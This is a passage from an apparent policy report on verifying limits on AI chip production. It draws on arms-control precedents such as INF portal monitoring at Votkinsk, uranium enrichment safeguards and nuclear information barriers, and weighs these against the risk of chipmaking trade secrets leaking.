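Counters cover only the machines they are attached to, so inspectors would also have to check the building against its declared floor plans for undeclared machines and unlisted exits. Baker suggests using simple video and audio recorders to detect secret construction at data centres, and inspectors could use them at fabs too.

In many fabs, the floor below the production area holds the pumps, pipes and power supplies for the machines above. Inspectors could compare this equipment with the declared list of machines without going near the machines. This would only be a rough check because machines can share equipment.

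Layout checks would probably be the hardest of these measures for a chipmaker to accept, because they require access to the whole building. Fabs often add and move machines, so outdated drawings would cause false alarms. Even a perfect match between the drawings and the building would not show how much the declared machines had produced.

### Votkinsk and Magna

Under portal monitoring, inspectors stay at the gates and check what leaves, but they have no general access to the inside. The main precedent comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km.

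The Soviet Union had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, at the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, about 1,000 km north-east of Moscow, and was still assembling a permitted intercontinental missile, the SS-25, there. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 m long and the SS-25's was 3.07 m, so inspectors had to look for a 20 cm difference inside a closed canister.

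Ritter, one of the first American inspectors at Votkinsk, recalls in *A Nuclear Weapons Treaty Died Today* (2019) that Moscow disclosed the resemblance only in November 1987, a month before the signing. He says the negotiators added portal monitoring at the last moment and left the technical details for later.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could each station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, 24 hours a day, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter and examine outgoing vehicles but could not enter the plant. To reciprocate, the United States opened Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* notes that this production had ended in June 1987, a year before the treaty took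 effect. The plant was still making other rocket motors.

Monitoring began in July 1988. The treaty's inspection protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed each plant one main portal and at most two other exits, which the inspectors could fit with sensors. It set out the following procedure for shipments through the portal:

1. Before a shipment reached the portal, the host had to declare it if it was large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile or that missile's longest stage.
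2. Inspectors could weigh and measure any outgoing vehicle, but had to let it go if it was too small or too light.
3. If a vehicle was large and heavy enough but the host said it contained no such missile, the host had to prove it.
4. If the host declared a missile, inspectors could measure the canister and make an image of its contents. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened.

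At Magna, the size limit came from the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 m long and 1.02 m in diameter. The two countries lowered the length limit to 3.25 m in December 1989. Soviet inspectors measured loads with a tape and a rod. The Federation of American Scientists puts the traffic at 400 to 500 vehicles a week, and because of the size limit, inspectors did not have to search them all.

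At the end of each month, the inspectors reported how many vehicles declared to contain missiles had left the plant, and both governments kept an original copy of the report (Federation of American Scientists, *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*). This record prevented later arguments about what the inspectors had counted.

At Magna, the United States built a two-mile double fence and a new road so that all large loads would leave by one route. It also built housing for the Soviet inspectors, and the Soviet Union had to pay the $1.6 million cost. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States hired a contractor for $1.8 million to run the equipment at Votkinsk, and the company supplied up to 23 of the 30 inspectors.

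The Americans started at Votkinsk with clipboards and measuring tapes. By June 1989 they were using closed-circuit television, traffic gates and infrared measuring equipment. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that month that American technological "overkill" had sometimes caused delays. The most important instrument, an X-ray system called CargoScan, was not ready until early 1990. It could measure a missile's second stage inside its canister.

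CargoScan then caused the most serious dispute of the monitoring. Soviet officials objected to the joint operating procedures, the safety arrangements and the storage of its data on magnetic tape. On 1 March 1990 they refused to let the Americans X-ray a railcar that contained a missile. The railcar stayed under constant observation in a building in the American compound until 9 March. The inspectors had its canister opened before the Soviets removed the railcar. According to the Federation of American Scientists, two more railcars with missiles left the same day after a manual inspection but no X-ray.

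US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, which the Los Angeles Times (1990) described as probably the highest-level complaint about the treaty until then. Experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures, and CargoScan was in use by the end of March. The Americans had monitored the plant for nearly 21 months without the instrument their government considered critical.

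INF monitoring ended at both plants on 31 May 2001, but American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under the START treaty. START did not allow X-rays, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. Instead, inspectors measured and visually inspected each canister, and recorded a unique identifier on each missile.

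START also gave Russia the right to monitor a missile plant in Promontory, Utah, but Russia had not used this right, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The right lapsed in 2001 because the United States had stopped producing the missile assembled there. A source close to the negotiations on a new treaty told RIA Novosti (2009) that Moscow wanted to end monitoring at Votkinsk, partly because Russia had not monitored similar American plants since 2001. The last US inspectors left Votkinsk in December 2009, according to AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009).

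The two sides could learn very different things. At Votkinsk, the United States could count the mobile missiles that left Russia's main missile plant. "You can't count mobile missiles from space," a Republican congressional aide told The Washington Times (2009). At Magna, the Soviet Union could mainly confirm that a plant that had already stopped making Pershing motors was not shipping any more. Neither side could tell from monitoring the gates whether the other was building missiles elsewhere.

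### How far the comparison holds

The greatest difference between missiles and chips is size. An 800 mm² die of normal thickness weighs about 1.4 grams. The 30,000 dies that the hypothetical fab hides each month would weigh about 43 kg and, even in trays, would fit in the back of a car. A day's share of about 1,000 dies would fit in a suitcase.

A size limit would therefore help little at the outer gate of a chip factory. Inspectors would have to search almost every vehicle, parcel and bag, including those of thousands of employees. They would also find many boxes of wafers for phones and other products, which look much like boxes of AI wafers from the outside.

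Putting the gate inside the building would be more practical. A fab has to keep dust out of its production area, so it tends to limit the openings for materials. Inspectors or instruments at those openings could record every wafer carrier as it left, and cameras could cover the other doors. An employee might still smuggle out a few dies, but removing 1,000 every day would require accomplices and leave gaps in the fab's records.

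Portal monitoring would be easier at packaging plants. Finished packages are larger and fewer than dies, and an X-ray could show the HBM stacks beside the logic dies, much as CargoScan showed the length of a missile's second stage. Packaging companies already use X-rays to look for faults. But START's negotiators did not allow X-rays at the missile plants, so an agreement should not depend on both sides accepting X-rays.

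Several of the INF rules would work for chips with little change. The host could declare each shipment before it reached the gate, send all covered goods through one exit, and bear the burden of proving that a suspicious box contained no covered goods. Both sides could sign a monthly count.

Random openings would also be useful, but eight a year would be far too few. If a missile plant shipped 40 missiles in a year and four were banned missiles in disguise, eight random openings would have a 61% chance of finding at least one. The hypothetical fab ships 4,800 lots of wafers a year, and in the earlier example it would have to hide 134 of them to build 50,000 secret chips. If it shipped those lots under false labels, eight openings would have only a 20% chance of finding at least one.

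CargoScan also came into use late, nearly 21 months after monitoring began, mainly because it took so long to build and install. Nvidia brings out a new generation of AI chips about every two years or faster, so a similar delay could last for most of a generation. The two governments should test the instruments and agree on the operating procedures before the limits take effect.

### Identifying what passes the counter

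A correct count is of little use if the objects are fakes. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro arranged for inspectors to be shown non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial numbers, in place of servers already smuggled to China. A state could use the same trick at a chip plant by filling a storeroom with rejected dies or putting a weaker chip's label on a powerful one. Scales and light beams would not detect either substitution.

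Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works and examining its labels for signs of tampering. For packaged chips, inspectors could choose a few at random, watch the plant run them and compare their built-in numbers with the production records. For bare dies, they could compare a sample with a reference die under a microscope. Inspectors would need to choose the samples themselves, since an operator could easily keep a tray of genuine chips to show them.

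### What exists and what is only proposed

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Machine logs, carrier readers and test records | In use at chip plants for the operators' own purposes |
| Tamper-evident seals | In use by the IAEA |
| Surveillance cameras | In use by the IAEA; listed as portal equipment under START |
| Checks of buildings against declared drawings | In use by the IAEA |
| Portal monitoring | Used at missile plants from 1988 to 2009; X-rays from 1990 under the INF Treaty only |
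| Independent sealed counters on chipmaking machines | Proposed; suitable sensors exist |
| Monitored gates inside a fab or packaging plant | Proposed |

Even familiar devices might need new designs to withstand tampering by a state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which covers data centres rather than factories, lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to develop. It recommends pilot programmes and tests in which experts try to defeat the proposed systems. A sensible first trial for chip plants would be to put a counter on one die-picking machine and have a team try to get dies past it uncounted.

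## What inspectors could learn besides the count

An inspector who enters a chip plant to check a count will also learn other things. TSMC and its customers would worry mostly about Chinese competitors copying their methods. Inspections could expose Chinese chipmakers' methods too, along with the foreign machines and suppliers they depend on, which Washington could then try to cut off.

### What each side would give up

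A chipmaker's most valuable secret is usually its process recipe, which specifies the machine for each step, the order of the steps, and settings such as temperature and gas flow. Leading firms also guard their yields, their choice of tools and the layout of their fabs. TSMC also has to protect its customers' secrets. A counter that identified the mask for each AI product would reveal how many wafers Nvidia and Google had ordered, months before the chips went on sale. Competitors and anyone trading the companies' shares could use that information.

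SMIC makes up for its lack of EUV machines by exposing the same layer several times. TSMC already knows the general method, since it made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV. American inspectors would learn more from seeing which machines SMIC uses, how many dies it loses, and whether Chinese tools have replaced foreign ones at the difficult steps.

Inspectors' findings could lead directly to new sanctions. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which campaigns for tighter export controls on China, cites a report that Chinese fabs have upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand parts and help from outside engineers. It also notes that the suppliers of Huali's planned 7-nanometre line are unidentified. The committee wants Congress to ban servicing of controlled tools in China's advanced fabs, even tools that their makers sold legally. An inspector who recorded a machine's serial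 number could ask its maker for the name of the original buyer, then look for whoever had resold it. Unless the agreement protected suppliers identified in this way, a fab could lose several of them after a single visit.

An accurate yield figure would also influence the argument in Washington over whether export controls work. SemiAnalysis's estimates contradict the committee's claim that SMIC has yet to make advanced logic chips in volume. If inspections showed that SMIC was doing better than the committee believes, Congress might respond with tighter controls.

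Satellites can find large fabs, so a plant's location is rarely secret. Inspectors inside would also learn where power, purified water and gases enter and where the machines that are hardest to replace are, which would help anyone planning sabotage or a missile strike. Taiwan has at least as much reason as China to worry about this.

Much of this information is not visible to someone walking through a plant.

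| Secret | What a visitor could see | What would take data, samples or a long stay |
|---|---|---|
| Process recipe | Very little, unless a screen shows it | Recipe files; partly finished wafers |
| Tools and suppliers | Makers, types and number of machines; some serial numbers | Purchase and service records |
| Yield | Very little | Die-test results, or separate counts of good and bad dies |
| Customers' orders | How busy the plant is | Product codes and mask records |
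| Chip designs | Size of the dies; number of memory stacks in a package | Dies under a microscope |
| Weak points of the site | Entry points for power, water and gas; position of key machines | Full drawings; how quickly the plant recovers from a breakdown |

Samples vary in how much they reveal. Competitors can buy a finished chip and take it apart, so giving inspectors one for testing reveals little that would not soon be public. A wafer taken partway through production is much more sensitive because it still has temporary structures that later steps remove. At SMIC, these structures could show how the company makes fine patterns without EUV.

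### How chipmaking secrets have leaked

Recent prosecutions in Taiwan and South Korea show how secrets have leaked from leading chipmakers. Chen Li-ming, a yield engineer at TSMC, moved to Tokyo Electron Taiwan, the local arm of a Japanese toolmaker. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential files to help his new employer win orders. The files included details of etching equipment for TSMC's 2-nanometre process.

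Chen's contacts opened the files on their work laptops and let him photograph the screens, or sent him photographs. UDN's *台積電洩密案／台灣東京威力行銷主管湮滅證據 獲緩刑3年定讞* lists places where this happened, including a meeting room at TSMC's Hsinchu site, a bar, two engineers' homes and TSMC's packaging and test plant in Tainan. The copying began in August 2023, and TSMC reported it to the authorities in July 2025.

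Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the engineers' last appeals on 30 July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Chen will serve ten years, and three other former TSMC engineers received six, three and two. Tokyo Electron Taiwan has to pay NT$100 million (about $3 million) to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. The reports differ on what leaked besides the 2-nanometre secrets. Focus Taiwan mentions a 14-nanometre process, and UDN a 14-ångström (1.4-nanometre) one. UDN's version is more plausible because it says the court gave weight to this being TSMC's most advanced process. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre secrets reached anyone else.

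In the South Korean case, the secrets did reach a competitor, CXMT. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*, investigators found that a Samsung engineer called Park copied the recipe for an 18-nanometre memory chip, which had about 600 steps, by hand in 2016 and smuggled out 12 pages of notes. The same newspaper's *Ex-Samsung manager's apology for leaking tech to CXMT* reports that CXMT's own recipe was far from complete before Park joined but came together quickly afterwards, and that the order of its 615 steps barely changed from then on.

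This account relies partly on Jeon, a former Samsung manager who went to CXMT. His testimony in a related case helped reduce his own sentence from seven years to five, so it deserves some caution. Park is still wanted by Interpol. By December 2025 prosecutors had charged ten people, and Reuters' *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* (2025) reports that the authorities believe the leak helped China develop HBM. CXMT also allegedly gave equipment orders to a supplier that employed former SK Hynix staff, in return for details of SK Hynix's process, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Are Samsung, CXMT headed for an international legal showdown over chip secrets?*.

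The secrets in these cases came from insiders, who could open the files or remember the work and knew which details mattered. An escorted inspector who saw only closed machines and trays of dies would have neither advantage. Fabs already admit outsiders who are better placed to steal secrets, such as the toolmakers' engineers who install and repair the machines.

The cases are not entirely reassuring. The absence of arms-control inspectors from the court records means little, because none have ever worked in a leading fab. An inspectorate would need people who understand chipmaking, so it would probably hire them from the industry, and they might later go back to it. Inspectors who lived near a plant for years could get to know its staff and recruit some of them as spies. Arms-control treaties usually give inspectors diplomatic immunity, so the host could expel an inspector for spying but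 probably not prosecute one, and the threat of ten years in prison might not deter them.

### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

Uranium enrichment plants are the closest precedent. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, and pipes connect many centrifuges into groups called cascades. A plant built to make reactor fuel can also make highly enriched uranium for weapons if its operator changes the pipes or feeds the product through again. Inspectors could check a plant's declared uranium without entering the cascade halls, but from outside they found it harder to rule out secret production of weapons material. Governments feared that inspectors who entered the halls would learn how to build centrifuges, which could harm their companies and help other countries make nuclear weapons.

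Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany worked on this problem in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project from 1980 to 1983, together with the inspectorates of the IAEA and the European Communities. The United States thought inspectors should look for undeclared material and activities, but West Germany and Japan disagreed. The governments still agreed on specific technical measures and promised to apply them at current and future centrifuge plants. The United Kingdom and the United States joined in this promise, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require countries with nuclear weapons to accept inspections.

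Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, prepared a US working paper for the project. It dealt with a plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio, and described several degrees of access for radiation monitors:

- Inspectors install the monitors in the halls and service them.
- Inspectors install the monitors, but plant staff replace sealed parts, and the inspectors check the equipment remotely.
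- Plant staff do all the work in the halls, and inspectors check it remotely.
- Plant staff carry a sealed portable instrument through the halls while the inspector waits outside.

For the last option, inspectors would have needed proof of where the staff had taken the instrument and that they had used it correctly. Gordon and colleagues thought this arrangement was the most technically difficult and might not be feasible. They considered these substitutes only for radiation measurements. An inspector who wanted to check the layout of the pipes would still have to look at them.

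The project decided to let inspectors into the halls, but only occasionally and without warning. Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, refer to this as Limited-Frequency Unannounced Access. The main rules were as follows:

1. Inspectors could enter the cascade halls between four and twelve times a year at a plant with a capacity of up to 1,000 tonnes of separative work, enough to fuel roughly eight large reactors.
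2. The operator had to admit them within two hours of a request.
3. Inspectors followed agreed routes with an escort and compared the pipes and equipment with the declared design. They could also take agreed measurements and check seals.
4. They did most of their accounting work outside the halls, where they could weigh and sample containers of uranium.

Two hours gave the operator time to put away sensitive parts, such as a centrifuge open for repair, but not enough to remove a set of pipes for making weapons material and clean up afterwards. The number of visits was related to what inspectors wanted to detect. According to Durst and colleagues, the IAEA aims to detect within a month the production and diversion of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

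The compromise also worked because the most important secrets were hidden. A centrifuge's rotor spins inside a closed casing, so inspectors could follow the pipes between machines without seeing how the machines worked. An insider committed the best-known theft of centrifuge designs in the 1970s, before the project. He was A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco and later led Pakistan's enrichment programme.

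The rules became part of normal practice at commercial plants, but inspectors later needed more tools. In the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA began wiping surfaces with cloths and testing the particles for highly enriched uranium. Plants also grew beyond the capacity the project had assumed when it set the number of visits. The IAEA now recommends designing plants with room for cameras, seals and unattended monitors, partly because remote data can reduce the time inspectors spend on site.

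Even between the United States and the IAEA, trust was still fragile in the mid-1980s, when they were negotiating detailed procedures for the Portsmouth plant, which the US government cancelled in 1985. China has some experience with such inspections, having allowed the IAEA to inspect a Russian-built centrifuge plant in Shaanxi province. But the six governments in the project were allies, and the inspectors worked for international bodies. The project is therefore a better precedent for a joint inspectorate than for American officials inspecting a Chinese fab or Chinese officials inspecting a fab that serves Nvidia.

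### Managed access at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a more general set of rules for protecting secrets. Any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site it suspects of violating the treaty. The host must admit the inspectors but can use managed access to limit what they learn. It can remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment, log off computers, and restrict chemical analysis to whether particular substances are present. It can also let inspectors pick rooms at random instead of showing them every room. If the host withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way.

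Nuclear inspections have similar protections. A protocol published by the UK government (2024) requires the IAEA to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets". US nuclear regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also use the term "managed access" for procedures that protect sensitive information.

International inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Managed access is therefore well established for expected visits to declared plants, but not for inspections where another country has accused the host of cheating.

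The United States added restrictions when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and inspectors may not send samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. Inspectors also need a warrant if a plant's owner does not consent. The ban on exporting samples protects companies, but it means other countries must trust an analysis done in the United States.

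A chip agreement could copy the rule on samples without much loss, because inspectors can examine a die under a microscope at the plant. A right to refuse inspections would be far more damaging. China would probably demand the same right, and either side could then close a plant to inspectors whenever it had something to hide. The MIRI draft would require unmonitored plants to stop making AI chips, which would deter refusals, but only if both governments enforced it.

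### What these rules would hide in a chip plant

Many of these rules would suit a fab. Its machines are enclosed, as centrifuges are, and wafers travel between them in closed carriers. The host could switch off screens, cover manufacturers' labels and keep inspectors on a fixed route. It could ban their phones and supply the cameras and notebooks itself. Inspectors would look for undeclared machines and exits, and would count elsewhere.

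A two-hour limit would also make sense for the production area, because a fab could not remove a row of lithography machines in that time. It could easily remove some trays of dies, though, so storerooms would also need seals or cameras. American checks on exported equipment in China are currently far slower. According to a congressional letter quoted by the House Select Committee, visits need Chinese permission, can take weeks or months to arrange, and take place with security escorts. Inspectors would need much faster access, and Beijing has given little sign that it would agree.

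Covers would hide a machine's label, but often not what kind of machine it is. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus, and an experienced engineer could recognise many other tools by their shape, pipes and position in the line. Even on a fixed route, inspectors could estimate how many machines of each kind a fab had. Chinese fabs could not completely hide their use of foreign tools from experienced inspectors, although it would be harder to trace the seller without serial numbers.

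Inspectors could calculate a plant's yield without ever seeing a machine, by counting the good dies at the exit and the bad ones in the scrap store. Managed access therefore cannot hide the yield while preserving the scrap check. Doing both would require an instrument that confirmed the plant's declaration without displaying the yield.

A packaging plant would reveal less than a chip factory about how to make transistors, but more about future products. Inspectors could see the die sizes and number of memory stacks in unannounced chips. The host could cover chips as they moved between machines, but inspectors would still need to examine some to confirm the count. Delaying reports on individual products to the other government would protect launch plans, although the inspectors would know the details immediately.

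The packaging plant would also have to control access to its computers. UDN lists the packaging plant in Tainan among the places where TSMC's engineers shared screens, even though the secrets concerned work done in fabs. An inspector at a packaging plant could therefore get close to a fab's files without visiting the fab.

### Whether inspectors need to enter fabs

TSMC could reasonably argue that the risk of leaks rules out any entry to its fabs. Its lead over SMIC depends partly on knowledge that could not be taken back once leaked, and the Samsung case suggests that one recipe can save a competitor years of work. Taiwan has imprisoned its own engineers for leaking such technology to a Japanese supplier, so it is unlikely to welcome inspectors from Beijing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* acknowledges more generally that countries may regard on-site inspections as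 intrusive.

Keeping only the newest lines closed to inspectors would not fully answer this objection. Most AI chips are made with older processes than the ones in the Taiwanese case, so inspectors would not need to visit a 2-nanometre line until it began to make AI chips. But an inspector on a 3-nanometre line would still see many of the machines that TSMC uses for its next process.

Inspectors can do most of the counting at the fab's exit, in the scrap store and at the packaging plant. Entering the production area would mainly help them find undeclared machines and exits. They could use cameras around the building to watch for new exits, and do much of the remaining checking in a few visits a year, under rules like those for cascade halls at uranium enrichment plants.

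This reply is convincing for a first agreement, because the extra information from regular entry to fabs would probably not justify the risk to TSMC or the likely resistance from Taiwan. Keeping inspectors at the gates would also prevent them from looking over the tools in Chinese fabs. But it would not protect Chinese suppliers if inspectors also checked the fabs' purchases, as in Mauricio Baker's design. A list of who sold and repaired each machine could harm China more than letting inspectors walk past the machines four times a year.

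## Equipment that both sides can trust and that reveals only the agreed result

Two governments that distrust each other must both be able to trust a counter installed in a chip plant. The inspecting side needs authentication, which is assurance that the device's readings are accurate. The host needs certification, which is assurance that the device is safe to run and reveals only the agreed result. Nuclear specialists have worked on this problem since the late 1980s, because an instrument that can recognise a warhead can also reveal the warhead's design.

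Meeting one need makes it harder to meet the other. To certify a device, the host has to examine it, perhaps alone, which *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls a prime opportunity for tampering. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, inspectors had to send their equipment to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and stored it between inspections. The inspectors' own checks mostly confirmed that the neutron detector responded to a test source. If inspectors had kept the equipment themselves, the host would have had to worry that they had added hidden transmitters.

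### How an information barrier works

An information barrier lets an instrument measure something secret and show only an agreed result. A well-documented example is the AVNG, a plutonium detector designed under the Trilateral Initiative. In this project, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for ways to inspect plutonium from weapons without revealing warhead designs. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe how it was meant to work:

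1. Sensors in a shielded enclosure measure the neutrons and gamma rays coming from a closed container.
2. Simple computers in a shielded cabinet analyse the measurements. They have no hard drives, nobody can rewrite their software, and their working memory clears when the power goes off.
3. The computers compare the results with thresholds that both sides have agreed.
4. A display answers each question with yes or no. The link to it carries data in one direction only, so nobody can send commands in through the display.

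A separate circuit, the "security watchdog", cuts the power if anyone breaks into the system during a secret measurement, which erases the data.

The AVNG also has an open mode, in which inspectors measure plutonium that is not secret and see all the data. The measuring equipment receives no signal indicating which mode is on, so correct results in open mode are evidence, but not proof, that it also works when the measurement is secret. An altered device might detect a secret measurement in some other way, such as by the date.

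### Agreed attributes or a trusted template

According to *Testing the AVNG*, the AVNG checks an object for three agreed attributes: whether it contains plutonium, whether it contains more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapons. An object could pass without ever having been part of a warhead. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the negotiators accepted this because proving that an object was a warhead would have raised far greater security concerns.

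The alternative is to compare each object with a template, a reference object that both sides accept as genuine. For warheads, inspectors could pick one at random from a deployed missile. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, note that template comparison works with simpler detectors and takes minutes instead of hours. But the device usually has to store the template's secret measurements, and if the template is fake, a match doesn't show that an object is genuine. Checking attributes avoids both problems, but *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that a list of attributes specific enough to describe real warheads may be secret.

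Templates would be easier to get for chips than for warheads. Inspectors could buy a B300 on the open market and use an X-ray of it as the reference. For chips not yet on sale, the two sides would need either a sample from the plant, which inspectors would have to trust, or an attribute test. A loose attribute, such as "has a logic die larger than 400 mm²", would reveal little about an unannounced design, but it would match some products unrelated to AI.

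### What researchers built and found

American specialists built two prototypes of the plutonium detector and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. Both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the system showed no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues report that the team spent a lot of time looking for the causes. They suggest showing the host error codes on a private display, fed by a one-way link that would assure inspectors the host was not interfering.

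The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, when the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in it than their predecessors. Its final report said the working group had "found no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the inspections. The AVNG came later. The United States paid for it and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, built it, according to Smith's *AVNG*. *AVNG System Demonstration* reports that VNIIEF showed it to American and Russian specialists in June 2009, running it in both modes with several kilograms of plutonium.

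The United Kingdom and Norway began developing another information barrier together in 2007, although Norway has no nuclear weapons and could not be told how British ones work. Their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, reports that they tested it in 2012 at Dounreay in Scotland, on plutonium samples of several hundred grams. They improved the analysis and tested the barrier again in 2014 on standard samples. It could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments still described it as a research tool.

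A practice inspection at a British nuclear weapons site in 2010 showed that inspectors need to know about a device's surroundings to trust its results. The British hosts would not tell the Norwegians playing the inspectors how the containers were built. The inspectors therefore could not judge whether their seals and detector would work on those containers, or whether the hosts could fool the detector. Inspectors at a packaging plant would have a similar problem if managed access kept them from seeing how packages reached the counter.

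Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that no information barrier had yet satisfied both sides, which they blamed on a lack of trust in the electronics. Their test required the host to allow measurements of secret objects and inspectors to trust the results, which might mean examining the device afterwards. The final report of the Trilateral Initiative seems to contradict their conclusion, but their test was stricter.

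Their solution was to use electronics simple enough to check. They built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s whose processor has about 4,200 transistors. It sorts gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and compares the counts M with the template's counts T:

χ² = Σ (M − T)² ÷ T

A large value means that the objects differ. The team measured a cobalt source 150 times, then measured the same source with a little caesium added another 150 times. The results fell into two clearly separate groups, and each measurement needed two or three minutes at a typical count rate. But these were small laboratory sources, and the team chose the threshold for a match arbitrarily.

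Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, used no computer. Their circuit has about 500 parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to check with X-rays. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal. The circuit counts neutrons that pass through an object in two short time windows, one of which is sensitive to uranium-235. Inspectors see only the two counts. The ratio of the counts was 0.372 ± 0.008 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for a fake made of depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard deviations.

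That result comes from the two days when the neutron source was stable. On other days its output varied by more than 15%. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested fakes with the right material in the wrong shape. The circuit may be easy to check, but inspectors also have to trust everything connected to it, and the team has not yet worked out how to authenticate the detector, power supply and cables.

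Another approach disguises the secret before it reaches the electronics. A zero-knowledge protocol proves a statement without revealing anything else, and *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) applies this principle to comparing objects. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) developed a related method in which the host puts a foil of undisclosed composition in the neutron beam while inspectors measure both the template and the object. Inspectors can see whether the two readings agree, but cannot tell how much the foil contributed to them.

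### How both sides could come to trust a device

Joint design is a good start, because each side can ask for changes before anything is built. The United Kingdom and Norway wrote two versions of their software, one in the programming language Ada and one in simpler assembly code, to see which would be easier to authenticate. But joint design does not show that the device in the plant matches the drawings.

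Random selection helps with that. In a scheme that Kowitt and colleagues adopt from Engel and Danagoulian, the inspecting side supplies n identical units. The host takes n − 2 of them apart, and both sides use the remaining two interchangeably. If the inspecting side had altered two units, the chance that both would survive is

p = 2 ÷ [n(n − 1)]

With 15 units, that is just under 1%. The formula is too optimistic for a host worried about leaks. It seems to assume that a single altered unit would be detected because its count would differ from the unaltered unit's, but an altered unit could count correctly and also transmit secrets. The chance that a single altered unit survives is 2 ÷ n.

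| Units supplied | Chance that two altered units both survive | Chance that one altered unit survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 20% |
| 15 | 0.95% | 13% |
| 50 | 0.08% | 4% |

Random selection is therefore better at preventing false results than at preventing leaks, where shielding and one-way links matter more. It also fails if the host can alter the surviving units after the selection. Inspectors could guard against this by choosing one of the two units at random after use, taking it home and dismantling it. Warhead owners might refuse because the unit could still contain secret data. A chipmaker would have less reason to refuse, since a package counter would hold only production figures and the host could watch the inspectors erase them.

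Vavrek and colleagues propose a way to test a device for tampering without taking it apart. Before handing it over, inspectors run it with a secret series of random settings and record its output. When they get it back, they repeat the series and compare the outputs. In laboratory tests with a gamma-ray detector, this method exposed two fairly simple kinds of tampering, including an attack on the software library that handled the detector's data. Inspectors could test a package counter by sending a secret sequence of real and dummy packages through it at varying speeds. An altered counter might still pass if its hidden program started only on a certain date or at a signal from the host.

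Between checks, the device would need seals and joint custody. Each side could put its own seal on the box, with a random pattern like the scratches in the IAEA's metal caps, and the room could have two locks so that neither side could enter alone. But Vavrek and colleagues assume that a state could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace. Norway and the United Kingdom found it elaborate and slow to authenticate equipment and then keep it in secure custody. A counter on a packaging line would need this protection continuously for years, whereas a warhead detector might work for only a few hours.

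### When the monitored side makes the device's chips

The company under inspection might have made the chips inside the counter. Either TSMC or SMIC could add a hidden circuit to them, and Kowitt and colleagues say that current inspection methods cannot rule out hidden circuits among millions of tiny transistors.

Old processors reduce this risk, because someone designing a chip in the 1970s could hardly have planned to defeat an inspection today. But a company still makes the processor used in the Apple IIe, so inspectors would need old stock or a way to check new copies. The processor's large transistors and well-known circuit would make checking easier. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into using X-ray microscopy to do it.

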